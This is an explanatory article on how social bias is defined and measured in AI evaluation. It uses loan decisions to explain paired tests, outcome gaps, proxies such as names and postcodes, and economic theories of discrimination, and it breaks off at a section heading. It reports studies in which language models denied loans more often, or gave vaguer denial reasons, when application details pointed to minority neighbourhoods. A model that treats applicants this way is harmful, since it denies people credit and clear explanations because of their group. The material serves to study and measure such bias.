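# How social bias is defined in AI evaluation, and how names, addresses and other proxies carry group effects

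## How an AI system can treat groups differently without being told who belongs to them

In AI evaluation, social bias means roughly that a system treats people differently, or leaves them with different results, according to their social group, such as their race, gender, age or religion. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as people who share an aspect of identity, which may be permanent, dependent on context or a product of social convention. The paper also describes "bias" as a normative and subjective term. Two evaluators can agree about every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether the numbers show bias. Much of the disagreement concerns causes. Some definitions specify a mechanism, such as dislike of a group (taste-based discrimination) or the use of group membership as evidence of risk (statistical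 discrimination), while others refer only to a change in the system's outputs when the signs of a person's group change.

Most of the evidence is about large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most of it also concerns loans, jobs and advice in the United States, so it may not apply to other countries or other kinds of software. Lending is the easiest place to start because a loan decision is a yes, a no or an interest rate.

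### The same loan application, submitted twice

An applicant for a home loan earns $122,000 a year and wants to borrow $285,000, which is 76% of the value of the house. Debt payments take up 34% of the applicant's income, and the credit score, which summarises how reliably someone has repaid debts, is 745. These figures are the averages in a set of profiles that *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) simulated from real 2019 mortgage data. Someone submits the application to an automated system, changes one detail, and submits it again.

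The most direct change to a loan application is to the field marked "race", which reads "white" on one copy and "Black" on the other. If the system quotes a higher interest rate on one copy, the race field caused the difference, since nothing else changed. US lenders do hold this information. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity, but the law forbids them to base the decision on the answer.

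Even if a lender deletes the race field, an applicant's name, university or neighbourhood can still suggest race. Cook and Kazinnik replaced the race field with the name of a university. One version of the applicant had attended Howard University, a historically Black institution where about 1% of students are white, and the other had attended Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black.

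*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of neighbourhood using 8,373 real loan applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It ran each application through four language models twice, once with the area's real details and once with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but only 34.0% of the same applications when the details came from a White area. The form stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a much more direct clue to group membership than a street address.

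A difference can also arise when the form contains no information that suggests race, or when the system ignores any that it does contain. For example, a rule might approve any household with an income above $75,000. According to Census Bureau figures in *Map shows household income for every state* (Marsden, 2026), the median household income in 2025 was $59,022 for Black households and $90,931 for non-Hispanic White households. Half of the households in each group fall below that group's median, so the rule would approve fewer than half of Black households and more than half of non-Hispanic White households, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone and doesn't use race.

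The size of the resulting gap between groups depends on which measure of income the lender uses. The median Black household has about 65% of the income of the median non-Hispanic White household. The difference is smaller among full-time workers. In the second quarter of 2026, Black full-time workers had median weekly earnings of $1,029, about 81% of the $1,268 median for White full-time workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

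Real lenders consider more than income. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), a study of applications from 2018 and 2019, found that credit scores, debt relative to income and loan size relative to property value all differ by race and ethnicity. These differences seem to account for an important part of the gaps in approval, but not all of them. The rest of the gap could come from unequal treatment, or from something the data leave out, such as how often applicants fail to supply the right documents.

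### Why deleting the race field does not remove the information

A conventional scoring formula has a fixed set of inputs that the lender can see, whereas a language model takes in text. The lender, or a researcher standing in for one, writes out the application in words and adds an instruction to approve or deny it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then updates each list over many layers of calculation, using information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "University" come to reflect the word "Howard" just before it, and may also reflect a loan amount three lines up. Finally, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the application is denied if "deny" is more probable than "approve".

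The calculation depends on billions of internal settings, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Topics that regularly appear near the words "Howard University" in the training text, such as Black students, the city of Washington, and particular professions or politics, can influence those settings. The settings have no separate part for race that a lender could remove. The model's answer can shift even if nobody instructs it to work out the applicant's race and no single step in the calculation amounts to "this applicant is Black".

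Agarwal and colleagues used application forms that contained no information about credit history. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, still cited credit history as a reason for denial in 52.6% of cases when the application came from a Black area of Georgia, and in 45.9% when the same application carried a White area's details. Both figures cover only applications that the model denied in both versions. The model seems to have used the neighbourhood as a substitute for the missing information. The researchers point out that a fuller form might have made this less likely.

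"Fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a system is fair if it makes no explicit use of the group. In Gallegos and colleagues' formal version, a model meets this condition if its output stays the same when every group identifier is removed from the input. The condition is weak because a form that never mentions race has no racial identifier to remove, so any model meets it, whatever the model does with a surname or a postcode.

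Telling the model to disregard the information does not reliably solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision. The average gap in denial rates fell by about half for Llama-3.1-8B, from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.1 to 4.6. The researchers did not use the prompt format these models were trained on, which may have weakened the instruction.

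A signal, or cue, is any part of the input that indicates a person's social group. "Race: Black" is an explicit signal because it states the group, and "Howard University" is an implicit one because it only suggests the group. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the group label but is not the label itself. On the loan form, the field "university attended" is a proxy, and the entry "Howard University" in that field is a signal.

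A proxy usually carries information about more than one trait. Nearly all students at Brigham Young University belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so changing an applicant's university from Howard to Brigham Young changes their probable religion as well as their probable race. A variable may also have high proxy capacity, meaning it reveals a great deal about race, but no proxy use, meaning it doesn't affect a given system's output.

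### Paired tests and outcome gaps

Submitting one application twice with a single group signal changed is a paired test. Many researchers call it a counterfactual test, since it compares what happened with what would have happened had that detail been different. Cook and Kazinnik put it in symbols. Let *G* be the model, *p* the detail of interest and *r* everything else on the form. The model's two answers are

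*y* = *G*(*p*, *r*) and *y*′ = *G*(*p*′, *r*),

and *y* − *y*′ is the effect of changing *p* to *p*′. This works because a language model can run in a mode with no randomness, in which the same input always produces the same output. A human loan officer cannot judge a file, forget it completely and judge it again. Studies of human discrimination therefore have to compare averages over many decisions, while a test of a model can isolate the effect within a single case. What the test cannot do alone is explain the effect. It shows that the change from Howard to Brigham Young moved the interest rate, and leaves open whether race, religion or the reputation of the university did the work.

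An outcome gap is the difference between groups in the results they receive, whatever the cause. For conventional home purchase loans in 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. These applicants differed in their finances, where they lived and which lenders they used, so the gap does not show whether any one lender would have treated identical applications differently because of race.

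Either measure can show a difference where the other shows none. The $75,000 income rule would pass every paired test on race, because changing the race field doesn't change the result, but it would still produce an outcome gap. Conversely, if a system charged Black applicants with low credit scores a little more than otherwise identical White applicants, and Black applicants with high scores a little less, the group averages could match even though every pair differed.

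Researchers report these differences in a few standard units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The gap between 16.6% and 5.8% is 10.8 percentage points, even though the first rate is nearly three times the second. Lenders use basis points for interest rates, and each is a hundredth of a percentage point. A rise from 6.00% to 6.25% is 25 basis points, which adds about $710 in interest on a $285,000 loan in the first year.

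A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. An auditor might report a gap of 4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 7, meaning that the method used to calculate the interval captures the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. An auditor who wants to generalise beyond the test applications needs an interval even if the model has no randomness, because those applications are only a sample of the ones it could receive.

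### Getting the loan and being described fairly

A refused loan is an allocative harm, which *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes as the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities and burdens. Representational harms concern how a system portrays a group. They include stereotyping, demeaning language and erasure, the failure to recognise that a group exists or differs from others. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions being an autistic dad. The reply treats autism as a misfortune but does not deprive the user of money or opportunity.

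*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces such harms largely to training text. Some of that text is openly hostile, some is subtly slanted in how it frames a subject, and some cultures hardly appear in it. The filters that developers use to select "high-quality" text can add to the harm by removing what members of a group write about themselves and keeping what outsiders write about them. A question in a non-standard dialect may also draw a demeaning or condescending reply, so the user's way of writing acts as an implicit signal of group membership even when the user has mentioned no group.

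Representational harm is harder to measure than allocational harm, partly because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticise the way "harm" sometimes refers to a system's behaviour and sometimes to its effect on the world. They reserve the word for the effect, which they take to be the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. On that view, a stereotyping sentence is a behaviour that causes harm, and an evaluator who counts such sentences measures only the behaviour.

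The two kinds of harm also overlap. The reasons a lender gives for a denial describe the applicant and determine what the applicant can do next. Someone who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off and reapply, but an applicant whose letter gives the reason as "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute.

### One system, two verdicts

Mistral-7B, another model in the neighbourhood experiment, had almost the same denial rates for both versions of the applications. The only statistically significant gaps were 1.3 percentage points for Black areas in Georgia and 2.3 for Black areas in Illinois. But Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the applications that the model denied in both versions. For Hispanic areas of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, against 2.56 when the same applications carried a White area's details. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the denials with Hispanic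 areas' details and 7.7% of those with White areas' details. The model would therefore largely pass an evaluation that defines bias as a difference in decisions, but fail one that counts any difference in output.

Whether a model counts as biased can also depend on the direction of a difference. Cook and Kazinnik gave a model called Command R a short prompt with only a credit score and the applicant's race, and it quoted Black applicants rates averaging 97 basis points lower than those for white applicants. When they supplied a fuller financial profile, the same model quoted Black applicants rates 23 basis points higher. Both results count as bias if the term means any change in output that follows a change in race, and the first difference is much larger, but only the second result counts if bias means worse treatment of Black applicants.

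All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a lender might well use a larger one, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular bank. The problem of defining bias does not depend on the model's size. Researchers have approached it through paired experiments on loans and hiring, comparisons of different signals for the same group, and studies of the calculations inside models. Records of systems already in use add evidence about real applicants, although auditors often have to estimate race from a surname and an address. Discrimination law also has its own definitions.

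## Competing definitions of social bias, and whether they should name a cause

Researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for quite different findings. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers about bias in natural language processing and gives several examples. In one, a system's internal word representations placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In another, software that rates the emotion in a sentence gave different scores when the names changed. In a third, a filter marked tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filter disadvantages people because of how they write, while the word representations concern how a system portrays people in text.

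Most of the papers did not examine what "bias" meant. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent moral motivation and often dealt with accuracy instead. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

Three years later, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests and found that 22% were unclear about how a good model would behave. One test asks a model to fill in the country in "People who came from ... are pirates", and treats a preference for Somalia over Austria as ethnic bias. But Austria has no coast, so it isn't obvious that an ideal model would rate the two countries as equally likely. The test means little until its designers explain how they would want a model to answer.

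### Bias as a change in the output

Cook and Kazinnik explicitly define a model as socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical "hard inputs", whatever the input indicates about the person's social group. Hard inputs are observable, measurable facts, and in their loan experiments they are all numbers, such as a credit score. The definition covers both direct indicators of social group and proxies for it. It is mechanism-neutral, meaning that it doesn't matter why the response changes.

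In the notation of the paired test, where *p* is the group signal and *r* is everything else on the form, a model *G* is unbiased if

*G*(*p*, *r*) = *G*(*p*′, *r*) for every *r* and every pair of signals *p* and *p*′.

A single pair of applications with different answers is enough to show bias, but testing more pairs can't prove that a model is unbiased, because nobody can try every possible application.

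Whether a model counts as biased under Cook and Kazinnik's definition depends heavily on which facts count as hard. They treat an applicant's university as a group indicator, so a lender could not justify using it by arguing that it predicts future earnings. But if the lender replaced the university's name with the average salary of its graduates, that number could pass as a hard input, and the model could go on favouring the same applicants without counting as biased.

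Some psychologists define bias in people in much the same way. De Houwer (2019), in *Implicit Bias is Behavior*, describes it as something people do rather than something they possess. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, define it as the effect of social category cues, such as skin colour, on behaviour. The cue need not match the person's identity. If a lender rejected a white graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, because the degree suggested that the applicant was Black, this would still be bias.

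Gawronski and colleagues also reject accuracy as the standard, because they see no principled way to choose which population to use as the benchmark. To call a judgement biased because it exaggerates the real difference between Black and White people, a researcher would have to decide whether to compare the residents of a neighbourhood, a city or a country.

### Models that sample their answers

The formula above assumes a model with no randomness. Chatbots often choose each word partly at random, so the same application might succeed once and fail the next time. For these models the evaluator has to compare the probabilities of the answers:

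*P*(*y* | *p*, *r*) = *P*(*y* | *p*′, *r*) for every possible answer *y*.

One common measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

*D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y* | *p*, *r*) − *P*(*y* | *p*′, *r*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model approves an application 70% of the time with one name and 62% of the time with another, so *D* is 0.08. If an evaluator runs each version once, the two decisions will match about 55% of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that the name has no effect. Single runs can also suggest bias where there is none, because a model that approves both versions 70% of the time will give different decisions 42% of the time. With a thousand runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval would be the 8-point gap plus or minus about 4 percentage points. If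 the model's internal probabilities are available, the evaluator can read them directly instead of running each version many times.

Comparing averages can miss differences in how answers are distributed. One version of an application might always get an interest rate of 6.5%, while the other gets 6% half the time and 7% the other half. The average rate is the same, but *D* is 1. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that bias tests rarely measure the full distribution of answers.

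Averages across applicants can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose an evaluator submits 100 loan applications to a model with no randomness, once with an A-sounding name and once with a B-sounding name. The B name turns ten approvals into denials and ten denials into approvals. The average effect is zero, but the name changed the decision for 20 people, and the ten new approvals don't compensate the applicants who were denied. An evaluator can detect this by averaging the absolute differences between paired decisions, |*y* − *y*′|, which gives 0.20. If the model samples its outputs, the evaluator first needs to estimate each application's approval probability under both names, or the randomness will look like bias.

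### Definitions based on harm, gaps or a reference point

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". This covers both unfair decisions and demeaning portrayals. The definition names a cause in society rather than in the model. They deliberately separate harms from technical mechanisms, so whether an output counts as biased depends partly on the history of the groups, but not on whether the output reflects hostile training text or a statistical pattern.

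Other definitions compare only results. In the version of "group fairness" that Gallegos and colleagues give, a model is fair if

|*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G*′)| ≤ *ε*,

where *G* and *G*′ are now two social groups, *M* is a measure of their results and *ε* is the largest gap the evaluator will tolerate. *M* could be the approval rate, or the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan.

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) argue that any measure of bias needs a reference that states what "no bias" would look like. They define bias as the distance between the associations an evaluator observes and those in the reference. For example, suppose 70% of the gendered mentions of scientists in a text refer to men and 30% to women. If the reference is an even split, the distance is |0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.4. If the reference is a workforce in which 70% of scientists are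 men, the distance is zero. Both calculations are correct, so a reader can't interpret the result without knowing which reference the evaluator chose.

### Two lending models

Two imaginary lending models show how much the definitions differ. Model 1 applies an income threshold, like the $75,000 rule, and its decisions don't depend on names. It approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B because the group A applicants have higher incomes.

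Model 2 scores each applicant's finances out of 100, deducts 10 points if the name sounds like a B name, and approves anyone with at least 60 points left. Its applicants come from a different pool, in which group B has stronger finances. Before any deduction, 50% of A applicants score at least 60, while 70% of B applicants score at least 60 and 50% score at least 70. If every B applicant has a B-sounding name and no A applicant does, the model approves 50% of each group.

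| What counts as bias | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes with a group signal | Not biased | Biased |
| Approval rates differ between groups | Biased | Not biased |
| Unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural power asymmetries | Biased if B's lower incomes have that origin | Biased if the deduction has that origin |
| Worse treatment because of dislike | Not biased | Depends on the reason for the deduction |

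Model 2 has equal approval rates, but 20 out of every 100 B applicants score between 60 and 69 and are refused a loan they would have got with an A-sounding name.

The second row of the table also depends on how the evaluator measures outcomes. Suppose the people who would repay are exactly those above the income threshold in Model 1's pool and exactly those whose finances score at least 60 in Model 2's pool. If *M* is the share of these reliable borrowers who get a loan, Model 1 scores 100% for both groups. Model 2 scores 100% for group A but 71% for group B, because it approves only 50 of the 70 reliable borrowers in every 100 B applicants. This choice of *M* reverses both verdicts in the row, although the definition is still based on outcomes.

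Model 2 shows a direct effect of group membership. Economists tend to measure this kind of effect and can therefore miss indirect ones, according to *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022). The paper gives the example of an employer who applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone. If the police have discriminated against one group, its members will have more criminal records, and so a lower chance of a job than equally qualified applicants from other groups. Model 1 could work in the same way if past discrimination had lowered the incomes of B applicants who are just as able to repay.

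Cook and Kazinnik accept that their definition does not cover such cases. They treat fairness as a separate question that belongs to a wider moral debate, and say that a model can be unfair without being socially biased. Model 1 might be an example. *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) separates the two ideas differently. By its definitions, a model equally hostile to every group has high bias and high fairness. The same model would show no bias on Cook and Kazinnik's test, since changing the group wouldn't change the output.

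The separation makes bias easier to measure, but someone still has to defend the choice of hard inputs on moral grounds. Model 1 counts as unbiased only because the evaluator has accepted income as a hard input.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists have two classic explanations for why a decision-maker might treat similar people differently. Gary Becker proposed the first, taste-based discrimination, in 1957. In his account, the decision-maker dislikes dealing with a group and is willing to pay to avoid it. A lender with this taste would reject B applicants even when their loans would have been profitable. The main theoretical criticism, according to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), is Kenneth Arrow's argument that competition should eventually drive such firms out of the market. Later versions of the theory try to explain why that might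 not happen.

Edmund Phelps set out a model of statistical discrimination in 1972. Here the lender has no dislike of anyone and cares only about repayment. But an applicant's credit score is an imperfect guide, so the lender also uses the average for the applicant's group. In a simple version,

estimate = *w* × (applicant's score) + (1 − *w*) × (group's average score),

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the individual score is more reliable. Suppose two applicants both score 700, the average is 720 for group A and 680 for group B, and *w* is 0.8. The lender's estimate is 704 for the A applicant and 696 for the B applicant. The difference shrinks as *w* approaches 1. Better information about individuals should therefore reduce statistical discrimination, whereas it wouldn't change a lender's dislike of a group.

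The lender may also be wrong about the group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) shows that researchers can mistake false beliefs for taste. If the lender wrongly believes that group B's average is 650, the estimate for the B applicant falls from 696 to 690, and the gap between the two applicants grows from 8 points to 14. A researcher who assumes that the lender's beliefs are accurate can explain only 8 of those points, so the other 6 look like dislike. The 2019 version of the paper reviewed economic research on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs.

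These categories do not fit language models well. A model has no profits to give up, and there is no good reason to assume that it dislikes anyone. Hostile training text might still produce something like taste-based discrimination, and text that links a group with unpaid debts might produce something like statistical discrimination, including its errors. Cook and Kazinnik consider both possibilities and say they cannot cleanly tell which matters more. They lean towards taste, partly because the models systematically disadvantage one group. This pattern alone is weak evidence for taste, because the formula above also gives consistently lower estimates to the group with the lower average.

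### Should the definition name the cause?

One reason to leave the cause out of the definition is to avoid circular explanations. If someone says that a model denied a loan because it was biased, and the only evidence of bias is the denial, they haven't explained the denial. Gawronski and colleagues want "bias" to refer to the effect, so that researchers can propose causes and test them.

*Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022), a reply to critics, develops the argument. Two people can have the same prejudice but behave differently because one of them suppresses it, or they can behave identically even though only one is prejudiced. A definition that equated the attitude with the behaviour would make these cases harder to study.

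A definition that doesn't specify a cause is also easier to apply to a model. An auditor can change a name in the prompt and compare the answers without examining the model's internal calculations or deciding whether software can have a motive.

Critics can object that the right remedy depends on the cause. If Model 2 deducts points because it uses the name as a substitute for a missing credit history, adding the history might reduce the deduction. If the deduction comes from hostile associations in the training text, more financial data may not help, and the developer may have to retrain the model. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call the distinction between taste and beliefs valuable for designing policy.

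Supporters of the neutral definition accept that causes matter. Gawronski and colleagues consider attitudes and motivations important for designing ways to reduce bias, but see no reason to include them in the definition. De Houwer thinks most applied researchers would be happy to reduce biased behaviour even without a good theory of what produces it. Their position seems right as far as remedies are concerned, because a developer who wants to know why Model 2 deducts points must first discover that it does, and a neutral test is enough to show that.

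De Houwer calls his approach "amoral" because it doesn't require a judgement that the behaviour is wrong. But most people hear "biased" as a criticism, and Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with everyday usage. Two of their critics, Corneille and Béna, suggested that researchers replace the word with "effects of social categorization". Gawronski and colleagues declined because categorisation is itself a mental process and a cue can sometimes affect behaviour without it. For a language model, any blame would fall on the developers and the lender, and would probably depend more on what they knew and whether they tested the system than on whether its calculations resemble dislike or inference.

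Evaluators have more reason to study causes when they want to predict what a model will do in a new setting. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several models internally represented a user's expertise, even where tests of the models' answers found no gap. Altering these representations changed the models' behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task. Such a model could pass one test and fail another. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, call for "mechanism-aware evaluations" because different signals of the same group can lead to different conclusions.

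A supporter of the neutral definition could correctly reply that any gap in a new setting will count as bias once it appears, and that an internal association which never affects an output does no harm. But a lender deciding whether to use the model before any gap appears needs either tests that closely match the intended use or some understanding of the cause. This justifies limiting the conclusions drawn from a paired test, but not changing the definition. An auditor can report that a model was biased on 5,000 mortgage applications without knowing why, but needs further evidence to say anything about job applications.

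### Tasks where the answer should depend on the group

Another objection is that some answers should change with the person's group. Norman and Chen, who also criticize Gawronski and colleagues, give the example of directions for a wheelchair user, which should avoid the stairs. Gawronski and colleagues reply that this is still bias under their definition, but a desirable kind. They would call it undesirable to use the same cue when deciding on a pay rise.

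Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that AI evaluation has mostly ignored such cases. They examined 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models, and found that 32 were based on the idea that a model should treat all groups the same. In their own set of 16,000 questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

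Some of the questions are descriptive, meaning they have a factual answer. One asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop could forbid a baseball cap but might have to allow a hijab. Other questions are normative, meaning the answer depends on values. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts.

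Wang and colleagues use two scores. Let *A* be the number of questions on which a model correctly picks out one group, *N* the number on which it should do so, and *F* the number on which it picks out a group when it should treat both alike. Then

DiffAware = *A* / *N* and CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *F*).

A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 cases and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the others scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups the same scores zero on DiffAware.

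Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, two of the ten models in the study, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores further. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones also have difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the normative questions. They suspected that the models could recognise relevant differences but fell back on equal treatment because it was simpler. So they asked each model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before asking for a decision. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model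 and question set. The result fits their explanation, but a model can also raise its DiffAware score by distinguishing between groups more often in all situations, including those that call for equal treatment.

A low score on the normative questions may also reflect different values rather than a missing ability. The answer key supports extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and many people disagree with that policy. Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values. The descriptive questions are therefore better evidence that a model shouldn't always ignore group membership.

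Some definitions of social bias include a moral condition. Tonneau and colleagues count a difference between groups as bias only where group membership should not affect the outcome. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, describes harmful bias as the use of information in normatively unacceptable ways. For example, nurses may be statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would still be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that the way language models learn gives them no basis for telling acceptable uses of a pattern from unacceptable ones.

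For most loan decisions, these definitions and the neutral one lead to the same conclusion, because few people would defend charging two applicants with identical finances different rates based on race. They differ on a question about the US military draft, which has historically applied only to men. A model that correctly gives a man and a woman different answers is biased under Gawronski and colleagues' definition but not under Tonneau and colleagues'.

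## What makes a variable a proxy

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes the claim that "postcode is a proxy for race" from the claim that "the credit-scoring model uses postcode as a proxy for race". The first is about proxy capacity, which postcode has because people of different races tend to live in different places, whether or not any lender looks at postcodes. The second is about proxy use, which occurs only if the postcode affects the model's scores.

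Some definitions add further conditions. Tschantz breaks them all down into seven relations. An imaginary city with two postcodes of equal size, North and South, can illustrate these relations. White people make up 90% of North, Black people make up 90% of South, and the two groups have equally good finances on average. A credit-scoring model deducts 20 points from everyone who lives in South.

| Relation | In the imaginary city |
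|---|---|
| Capacity | A guess at someone's race from their postcode is right 90% of the time |
| Proxy use | Changing an applicant's postcode from North to South lowers the score by 20 points |
| Target unused | The model has no race field |
| Bottom-line impact | Black applicants score 16 points lower on average |
| Consequential use | The 16-point gap exists because the model uses the postcode |
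| Substitution | The model uses the postcode because it has no access to race |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the postcode because the postcode indicates race |

Black applicants lose 18 points on average and White applicants lose 2, a gap of 16 points, because 90% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants live in South.

An auditor can check capacity, use, the absence of a race field and the gap separately. The last three rows are harder to establish because they are claims about how those facts depend on each other. As with the two imaginary lending models, stronger finances among Black applicants could hide the effect of the deduction, and a gap could come entirely from differences in income. To test whether the postcode causes the gap, the auditor can give every applicant the same average postcode value and recalculate the scores. Everyone in the city then loses 10 points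 and the gap disappears. The auditor could instead delete the postcode or mark it as missing, but Tschantz warns that these methods can give different results.

Substitution and capacity-induced use usually go together, but not always. Suppose that in an unsegregated city, postcode and race are unrelated but each helps to predict default. Postcode does so because some areas flood. Race data is free, postcode data costs money, and a lender needs just one of them. The lender will buy the postcode data only if the law bars it from using race. The postcode then replaces race without revealing it. The opposite can also happen, because some training methods give weight to every input that correlates with default. A model trained this way would use a postcode that reveals race even if it also had a race field, so the postcode would not be a substitute.

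An auditor can test for substitution by training the model twice, with and without a race field, and comparing the weight on the postcode. If the deduction for South shrinks from 20 points to 5 when race is included, the other 15 points were standing in for race. This test can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, splits the weight equally between two identical inputs, so an auditor could conclude that either one was a proxy for the other.

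Tschantz does not settle on a single definition of proxy discrimination. He thinks the case for using the term grows as more of the relations hold and as each becomes stronger, with no firm cut-off.

### Measuring how much a variable reveals

Correlation is the obvious measure of capacity, but its size depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with the protected group worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells hiring software worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it isn't clear which correlation matters. For an audit of one lender, the lender's own applicants seem the sensible population to use, since they are the people whose race the model could infer.

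A single value can also reveal group membership even when its correlation with the group is weak. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 3,000 belong to a particular group. One hundred of the applicants attended the same university, and 95 of those belong to the group. Anyone who sees that university on a form can be 95% sure the applicant belongs to the group. But the correlation between attending the university and belonging to the group is only about 0.14, because the other 2,905 members of the group didn't go there.

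In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test for proxies based on the highest share of group members in any part of a variable, instead of an average. For a variable with separate categories, such as university, the auditor calculates the share in each category. For a numerical variable, such as length of credit history, the auditor first divides the values into ranges, for example ten with equal numbers of applicants, and calculates the share in each. The variable counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*.

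The threshold depends on how common the group is. Let *π* be the group's share of all applicants, also called the base rate. Let *B* be the strength of evidence that the auditor requires, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. It measures how many times more common a value is among group members than among everyone else. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds of membership, *π*/(1 − *π*), by *B*. Converting the new odds back into a share gives

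*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*).

With *B* = 19 and a group that makes up half of all applicants, *T* is 9.5/10, or 0.95. With the same *B* and a group that makes up 3%, *T* is 0.57/1.54, or about 0.37. In both cases, the auditor flags a value that is at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it.

A fixed 95% rule would protect small groups much less. If a value is 19 times as common in a group that makes up 3% of applicants, 63% of the people with that value are outside the group, because outsiders far outnumber members. For 95% of them to be members, the value would have to be about 614 times as common in the group. For a majority that makes up 80% of applicants, 4.75 times would be enough. The rule would therefore miss some values that are more strongly associated with a minority than the values it flags are with a majority.

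Sharma tried the test on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the group. In one variable, group members clustered in a narrow range of values. At the strongest setting reported, they made up 91% of the region where their share was highest, yet the variable's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02. The highest of several shares tends to be too high by chance, particularly if some regions contain few people, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw share. An auditor who only has race imputed from surnames and addresses also needs a lower threshold, because errors in the estimates hide some of the clustering.

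The choice of *B* can decide whether a variable counts as a proxy. In 2018 census survey data from California, people in the category "some other race" made up 11.7% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high school diploma. Sharma used *B* = 3, which gives a threshold of 28%, so education counted as a proxy. It would not have counted with *B* = 19, which gives a threshold of about 72%. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation running the test and suggests using variables lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

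Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a lender has an obvious interest in a standard that lets it choose how much evidence counts.

### Innocent variables that reveal a group together

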